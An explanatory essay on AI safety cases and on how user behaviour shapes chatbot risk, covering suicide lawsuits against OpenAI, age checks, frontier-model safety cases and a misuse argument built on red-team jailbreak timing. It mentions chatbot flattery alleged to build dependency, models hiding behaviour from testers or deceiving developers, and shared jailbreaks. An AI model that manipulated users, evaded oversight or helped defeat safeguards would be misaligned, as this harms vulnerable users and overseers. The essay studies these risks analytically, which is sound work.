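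Weekly figures also understate how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over a year would still be 0.15% if the same people expressed suicidal intent every week, and about 7.5% if each week's group were an independent sample, so the true figure must lie between the two. A developer could concentrate on a small group of users with lasting difficulties if the figure is near the lower end, but near the upper end almost any user might need protection at some point, and a fixed list of vulnerable users would miss most of those who do.

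The estimates depend on a detector, which could err in either direction. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. It would also miss anyone in distress who typed nothing about it. Even so, the 0.15% would have to be more than a thousand times too high for a service of this size to have fewer than 1,000 such users a week.

### Replies that change the next message

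The refill bot shows how a chatbot can change its own operating conditions. Suppose that in any month, 4% of patients who did not ask about a dose the month before do so now. If the bot passes these questions to a pharmacist, 10% of the patients who asked will ask the bot again the next month. If it answers them itself, 90% will, because they have learned that it works. With *b* for the 4% and *r* for the share who ask again, the share of patients who ask about doses settles at

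*s* = *b* / (1 − *r* + *b*)

With the same patients, the bot that hands over does 4.3% of its work outside the domain, and the bot that answers does 28.6%.

A short trial would miss most of this effect. If the pharmacy switched from the first bot to the second, the share would be only 7.7% after a month and would take about six months to reach 19%. For a chatbot, *p* in the earlier sum for total risk therefore depends partly on how it has responded to past requests, so developers can't reuse an old measurement of *p* after they change the replies.

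Several lawsuits against OpenAI also centre on feedback. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight US state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege that some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion served to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. If that is right, some users became dependent only after they started using the models, and a survey of new users would not have identified them.

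These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the claims against it in similar cases. It is also hard to separate cause from effect using transcripts alone. Someone who is becoming more isolated may turn to a chatbot more often, and its replies may deepen the isolation, relieve it or make no difference. To find out which, researchers would need to assign comparable people to different styles of reply and follow them for weeks, with safeguards for anyone who got worse.

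Long conversations give feedback more time to take effect and can also weaken the model's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised an update to strengthen safeguards in longer conversations.

As a hypothetical example of such a decline, suppose the chance of an unsafe reply is 0.1% per message for the first 50 messages and 1% after that, and that errors are independent.

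| Length of conversation | Chance of at least one unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| 50 messages | 5% |
| 200 messages, if the rate had stayed at 0.1% | 18% |
| 200 messages, with the higher rate after the 50th | 79% |

A developer who tested only conversations of up to 50 messages and assumed a constant rate would predict 18% for the longer ones. Some of the people who have the longest conversations may also rely on the chatbot most, so the safeguards could be weakest for the users who most need them.

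Engineers can test how a model declines over a long conversation without any users, by giving it long recorded conversations and checking its next reply. A recording cannot show how a person would have responded to a different reply, so engineers need live studies to measure changes in the user. Starting a new chat clears the model's context but not the user's mood, beliefs or habits. The refill bot's 12-message limit therefore restricts how far the bot can drift but does little about a patient who comes back every evening.

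### Narrowing the population by age

If some users are hard to protect, a company can try to exclude them or give them a different product. OpenAI restricts some content for users whom its age-prediction software classifies as minors. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, went further in November 2025 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. It still offered them other features, such as making videos and stories with characters, and announced that it would combine its own age model with outside age checks.

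Character.AI's rule limits what minors can do on the service but lets them stay, much as a robotaxi barred from freeways can still drive in town. The main remaining problem is probably minors whom the software fails to identify, since the restriction doesn't protect them.

Neither Character.AI's announcement nor OpenAI's gave measured error rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many minors each system misses. An overall rate would not be enough for a safety argument, which depends on how often the software misses the minors most at risk, and they may not be typical. For example, software that treats late-night use as a sign of adulthood might be least accurate for teenagers who cannot sleep. Developers would need to test the software on accounts whose owners' ages they had verified independently, and report the results separately by age group and pattern of use.

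Even an accurate age check solves only part of the problem. Suppose minors are 5% of a service's users and suffer 15% of the serious harm. If the software identifies 90% of them and the restrictions protect those completely, total harm falls by 13.5%. Nearly all the remaining harm falls on adults, who can also be isolated, ill or in crisis. Some excluded minors may also move to a service with weaker safeguards, in which case the first company's record would overstate the improvement in young people's safety.

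According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state attorneys general allege in their complaints that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app helped create a false appearance of safety. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. It is hard to argue that teenage users are unexpected when an app is rated as suitable for them, whatever the terms of use require.

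A recent case shows why missed detection and poor response need separate evidence. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports on the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, three months after OpenAI announced its age prediction. The family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Better age prediction would help only if the failure began with detection, because the software classified him as an adult. If it had identified him as a minor, the question is whether the protections for minors were adequate.

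### The Raine lawsuit

The best-known of these cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines say that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and that the conversations gradually became friendlier and more personal. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than an unforeseen edge case. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, though the ChatGPT count does not separate harmful replies from attempts to direct him to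 help. Fortune reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

In its court response of 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The company relied on terms of use that forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and forbid anyone from bypassing its protective measures or using it for suicide or self-harm.

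OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers also said he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. The family and their attorney, Jay Edelson, dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

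The case has since become part of a larger group. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, The San Francisco Focal reported.

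A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would keep it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The families answer that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. An earlier case against Character.AI's owner left the same question open. A federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025, but the case settled before the court decided them, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*.

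### Forbidden conduct and unforeseeable conduct

OpenAI's answer lists "unauthorized" and "unforeseeable" use together, but use is unauthorised if a rule forbids it and unforeseeable if the maker could not reasonably have expected it. The pharmacy should expect some patients to forget to tell the refill bot about a new medicine, which breaks no rule. Any company with a popular app should also expect some teenagers to open accounts without asking a parent, even though this does break a rule.

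A written prohibition suggests that the company had thought of the behaviour. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards, so the company had evidently considered both. Lawyers draft terms broadly, and a general clause does not prove that anyone foresaw a particular sequence of events. But a safety analysis deals with kinds of behaviour, so a clause against self-harm is reason enough to include self-harm in the analysis. Similarly, Tesla could not have made Autopilot safe by forbidding drivers to look away.

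A company can foresee that some users will behave in a certain way without knowing which ones. For example, OpenAI's own estimate implies that more than a million users express suicidal intent in a week. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if that is correct, the kind of behaviour may still have been foreseeable.

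In the Raine case, both sides' accounts suggest that Adam's state was at least partly visible. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, which implies that the model repeatedly detected signs of risk. If he then disguised his intentions, his later messages may have been harder to interpret, but the earlier ones were still on record. In Bajcsy and Fisac's terms, the AI's state *z* should have included the earlier messages, and the predictive action bound should have allowed for a user who reveals a risk and then conceals it.

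A court still has to decide who is legally responsible, which depends on whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the design was defective and whether the design caused the death. A user's earlier difficulties may bear on causation. In a safety case, they matter because people with such difficulties will be among the system's users. A verdict could not measure the overall risk either. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide in any year whatever chatbots did, and a lawsuit cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower that number.

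Courts may nevertheless ask questions much like a safety engineer's. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, describes an approach in which judges examine particular software features and weigh warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. The Raines object that ChatGPT did not end the conversations. Ending them would be an alternative design, and a court may have to ask whether it would have been safer.

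## Safety cases for models without a fixed use

The refill bot has a written domain, but people use ChatGPT and similar products for almost anything. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can argue that the model behind such a product is safe without stating where and how people will use it.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names two approaches to AI safety. Downstream safety, the traditional kind, assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car within its ODD. Upstream safety concerns a model's general abilities, such as helping somebody build a weapon or evading human control, whatever product the model is used in.

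### The case for assessing each use

McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit its force and make its control software very reliable. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot before they approach. An assessor who knew only the robot's strength and speed could not tell which protection it needed.

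Carmakers have a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which car it will go into, and the standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier states assumptions about the car, and the carmaker later checks them. One of the York authors advised on a flat electric motor of this kind. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. If a motor on a single wheel fails, it can pull the car to one side, whereas a car whose only motor drives an axle loses all its drive. McDermid and colleagues found it harder to analyse every possible layout than one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor has layouts.

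Khlaaf makes the same point through a comparison with aircraft certification, where authorities have no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf adds that the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different fields. For example, a model that confuses two drug names does far more damage in a prescription than in a crime novel.

Testing a general model leaves many rare faults undiscovered. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, borrow an example from the engineer Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. A billion test uses would reveal nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing every fault found would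 make the first system almost perfect but leave the second nearly as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect serious failures of general models to follow the second pattern. Limiting a model to one use can reduce the number of faults that users are likely to trigger, although the faults remain in the model.

What a test result means also depends on context. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time in some tests, while safety engineers often aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is measured per attempt and the second per hour. If one conversation in 100,000 includes such an attempt and 20% of attempts succeed, safeguards fail in two conversations per million. To calculate that rate from the test result, an assessor needs to know how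 often users make such attempts.

### The case for assessing the model

Some abilities are worrying in almost any product. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of hiding behaviour during testing and undermining human oversight. If a model hides its behaviour from testers, the evidence for every product built on it is suspect. McDermid and colleagues compare dangerous abilities with what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers analyse these risks separately because one event can damage several systems.

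The model's developer is also the only party that can change its training. A pharmacy can stop its bot from discussing chemical weapons, but it cannot remove knowledge of them from the underlying model. If the developer removes that knowledge, every product built on the model benefits, including those whose makers never thought about weapons.

The number of deployments makes it hard to assess each one. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents. If each built one, one assessor spending a working day on each agent would need about 90 years to assess them all. When people download a general model and use it directly, there may be no product maker to write a domain.

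Habli and colleagues object that a model cannot cause harm by itself. Its knowledge of biological threats can hurt people only if someone wants to cause harm and has the resources to act on what the model provides. A claim about a model's abilities therefore often contains an unstated claim about people. They conclude that "Context is Key, but Capability Assurance is Essential".

### Arguments that depend less on users

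AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable general models, known as frontier models. These cases state a context, but it can be extremely broad. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say that often "many users can use the system in open-ended ways". In their sketch of a safety case, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The safety objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷ per year. Nobody could confirm that figure by waiting for such events, so the developer has to support it with an argument.

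The simplest argument is inability, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a claim that a system is not capable of something "even absent any safeguards". If a model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, it doesn't matter how many users ask it to. For that kind of harm only, the safety case needs almost no assumptions about user behaviour.

Users can still weaken an inability argument by making the model more capable. They may find better prompts, connect it to other software or train it further. Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a buffer that includes a year of expected improvements, and require a new safety case once actual improvements exceed the buffer. Its size depends on a prediction about what users and other developers will do. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that testers can establish inability without understanding how the model works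 internally.

Inability arguments stop working as models gain dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a plan to rely on inability first, and on measures against misuse once a model has such abilities. By May 2025 Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for a new model. In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and claims that the safeguards will prevent it. The argument no longer depends on users obeying the rules, but the developer has to estimate how hard they will try to break them.

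An argument from trustworthiness is that the model reliably behaves as intended even though it could do harm. In principle, this behaviour protects against hostile users without limiting what they may ask. However, the model may not have enough information about the user to respond appropriately. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a model asked to rewrite a text may be unable to distinguish a user writing in a second language from one who is plagiarising.

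Researchers have also proposed deference, which means relying on a credible AI adviser's assessment that the model is safe. McDermid and colleagues doubt this would work, because an adviser trained on similar data could share the model's blind spots.

### A misuse argument, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument from safeguards for a hypothetical AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise expected large-scale harm of a certain kind above a chosen threshold. Three claims support it: that the assistant can raise this risk only by helping novices follow one particular route to harm, that its safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place.

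To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat them. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get useful answers. The result is a curve that shows how much time it takes to get a given number of answers. The developer adds time for banned accounts, then estimates the yearly harm:

expected harm = *a* × *D* × average chance of success

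Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The average chance of success depends on how long people persist. Suppose somebody would need *r* answers and could use *Q* a day. Without safeguards this takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards it takes

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days

where *E*(*r*) is the time spent defeating the safeguards. Some people will give up before then. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm expected without the assistant, because some people would succeed anyway.

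The safety case uses the red team's measurements in place of a promise in the terms of service, but almost every step still relies on claims about users.

| Question | What the argument assumes about people |
|---|---|
| Who are they? | Novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
| What do they ask? | The same requests, in the same order, as they would make without safeguards; the experts' list represents them |
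| How skilled are they? | Less skilled, on average, than the red team |
| How do they get access? | Through the developer's own service, which checks their identity and can ban them |
| How long do they need? | More than two weeks |
| How many try? | A fixed number a year, spread evenly, each acting independently |
| How fast do they work? | They gain nothing from more than three successful requests a day |
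| How do they react to a new trick? | They do not start more attempts because of it |

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that developers can choose cautious versions of all of them. For example, a developer who doesn't know how many people will try can use a deliberately high number. The independence assumption is more of a problem, because people share jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting an AI system to answer requests it should refuse. The assumed response to a new jailbreak is also doubtful, since news that one works could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

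An invented example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose 20 people a year try to cause harm with the assistant's help. Each needs 90 answers and uses three a day, and half of those still trying give up every 30 days. Safeguards add 60 days to each attempt. Of those who get all 90 answers, 1% succeed in causing harm. The table leaves out harm that would happen without the assistant.

| Case | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes a year |
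|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.100 |
| Safeguards, as described | 90 | 12.5% | 0.025 |
| Twice as many people try | 90 | 12.5% | 0.050 |
| Users defeat safeguards twice as fast as the red team | 60 | 25% | 0.050 |
| Half give up every 60 days instead of every 30 | 90 | 35% | 0.071 |
| Users can make use of nine answers a day | 70 | 20% | 0.040 |
| A shared jailbreak removes the delay | 30 | 50% | 0.100 |

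The safeguards cut the risk by three-quarters if the assumptions hold. But if there are twice as many users, and they are more persistent and defeat safeguards twice as fast, there are 0.2 successes a year, eight times the original estimate. The red team could have done its work perfectly in all of these cases.

The red team can provide good evidence about how long it takes to defeat safeguards, but Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for the number of attempts and people's persistence. These are hard to measure because people planning an attack are rare and hide what they are doing, whereas carmakers can film thousands of pedestrians to find out how fast they walk.

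The developer also continues testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation with example figures, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if somebody could cause the harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The argument covers only deliberate misuse by novices, so it would not cover the participants in the Oxford study who left symptoms out of their messages, or a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that safety cases may omit important risks in this way. A developer could fill the gap with further arguments, but each would need its own description of the users at risk. In 2024 the cyber template described a complete safety case for a frontier model as infeasible.

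### The 2026 critique

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept that safety cases could be useful for frontier AI but argue that most existing examples have lost much of what makes safety cases work in other industries. Their main complaint is that the frontier examples mostly justify a decision to release a finished model, whereas in traditional industries a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They say aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft do not crash in tests.

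Feakins and colleagues also criticise how frontier safety cases identify hazards. Some cases count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level. Such a threshold can exclude psychological harm from a chatbot that flatters its users, which an ordinary hazard analysis might include.

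Another criticism is that the cyber template rests its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, without an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. The explanation is important in an open-ended service because a model's failure on 50 hacking tasks doesn't by itself show that real attackers with different tools would fail too.

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that deceives its developers about its goals. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. In the weapons example, they doubt that developers can remove every dangerous text from the vast training data, so they add training to refuse and further safeguards. A named person must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Earlier controls can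 make safety depend less on how users behave, because a model that never learned something cannot reveal it to a persistent attacker. But the sketch gives no figures for the remaining risk, and somebody would still have to estimate how many people will look for gaps in the controls.

Clymer and colleagues' example, published the previous year, already addresses part of the complaint. It requires testing throughout deployment, and they describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". It addresses the point about development much less, because it starts with a model that already has the dangerous ability.

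Other critics doubt safety cases themselves. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they harm how developers reason, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. Bowen and others worry that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that good practice requires both evidence and continued monitoring, and that the UK defence rules Bowen and others cite do not allow testing to end there. They concede that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, which is a danger for a model whose users and abilities change from month to month.

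### Connecting the model to its uses

Habli and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which has four linked parts. The first is an ethics argument about balancing safety against fairness, privacy and people's freedom to choose. The second is a system argument, based on York's SACE method, that covers the whole product in use. The third covers models built for a specific purpose. The fourth covers general models, and is where arguments from inability, safeguards and trustworthiness belong.

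In one of their examples, a model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sometimes recommended sudden large changes to the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Such changes can damage the heart. The model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers changed the training to penalise large jumps, and the figure fell to 8%. They could do this because they knew the drug, the patients and the hazard. The developer of a general model knows none of these in advance, so a hospital that uses one has to identify the hazard itself and may be unable to change the training.

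The structure also lets several products share one argument about a general model. The developer could record the model's tested abilities, known weaknesses and safeguards in a file, and each product maker could cite it in its own safety case. The model would then be a safety element out of context, like the electric motor. McDermid and colleagues suggest starting from general kinds of failure and asking how each could appear in a particular product. For example, the file might record that a vision model performs worse on scenes unlike its training data. If a car was trained in France, its maker would then check whether German road signs differ in size or meaning.

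A reusable file would need to state its assumptions about users in a form that the product maker can check. Suppose the developer's misuse argument relies on identity checks and account bans, but the pharmacy lets patients use its refill bot without logging in to the developer's service. The developer cannot ban an individual patient, so that part of the evidence doesn't apply. The pharmacy's own login and the bot's limited access rights might replace it. Product makers must also check their own changes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that further training for a specific purpose can accidentally weaken a model's protections.

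Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on the model as little as possible. They want conventional software to check the model's actions where it can, and they ask AI companies to provide "hooks" that let product makers attach external guards. They expect less from guardrails inside the model, because these depend on the model's interpretation of the situation and so may repeat its mistakes.

For driving, they suggest dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs, small sub-domains each with its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and reduce speed earlier. A detector identifies the current sub-domain and selects the guard. Because each guard covers only one sub-domain, engineers can test it more thoroughly and design it to intervene less crudely.

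A general chatbot could work in a similar way, with one guard for medicine doses and another for electrical repairs. The dose guard might compare every number in a reply with a table of safe maximums. But the detector would have to recognise the subject from the conversation, which is much harder than recognising a motorway. Suppose the right guard misses one dangerous reply in 1,000, the wrong guard misses one in ten, and the detector chooses wrongly 5% of the time. The share of dangerous replies that get through is

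0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.6%

About 84% of them get through because the detector selected the wrong guard, so improving the guards would help very little until the detector improved.

### Limiting chatbots to one purpose

In the blog post *Chatbots*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover argues for abandoning general-purpose chatbots. He argues that a product meant to answer anything has an infinite number of ways to cause loss, so nobody can make it safe. The designers of a "Chatbot for X", by contrast, can define what it should do. A banking chatbot, for example, could check that every question and answer concerns accounts, loans or fraud alerts, and stop if one does not.

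Snover's post does not prove its claim that safety is mathematically impossible for general chatbots. One protection can cover an unlimited number of requests, as a drug pump's fixed maximum dose does. The argument is stronger for advice, where no single physical limit prevents the harm.

A stated purpose makes hazards easier to identify and can eliminate some of them. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a medical adviser does not need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can block such requests. The remaining hazards may still be serious. For example, a cooking chatbot's answer that "any bowl will do" is on topic but could still cause harm. Snover accepts that checking an answer's subject does not make the answer correct, and treats the remaining errors as ordinary software problems. That seems optimistic for a medical chatbot, whose safety also depends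 on information that patients leave out.

One reader of the post objects that a useful banking chatbot needs broad knowledge. A customer who asks why the bank refused a loan may need an explanation involving credit law, the economy and their personal debts. Designers who allow all these subjects lose much of the benefit of a narrow domain, but if they forbid them, the chatbot cannot answer a basic banking question. The same reader says that Microsoft's Copilot avoided a question about the company's former chief executive, and that they would have switched to a less restricted model if the answer had mattered.

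Snover hopes that a single interface could eventually pass each question to one of many certified specialists. This would keep the convenience of a general chatbot, but it would require the same kind of detector that micro-ODDs need, and some questions would belong to several specialists or none.

The effect of a restriction on safety also depends on what people do after a refusal. Suppose a bank's general chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gives harmful answers to 1% of them, which is 10 answers. The bank replaces it with a restricted chatbot that answers 700 of the 1,000 questions and gives harmful answers to 0.2% of those, which is 1.4 answers. Customers take 200 of the 300 refused questions to another chatbot that gives harmful answers to 4% of them, which adds eight. The total number of harmful answers falls only from 10 to 9.4, although the bank records a fall from 10 to 1.4.
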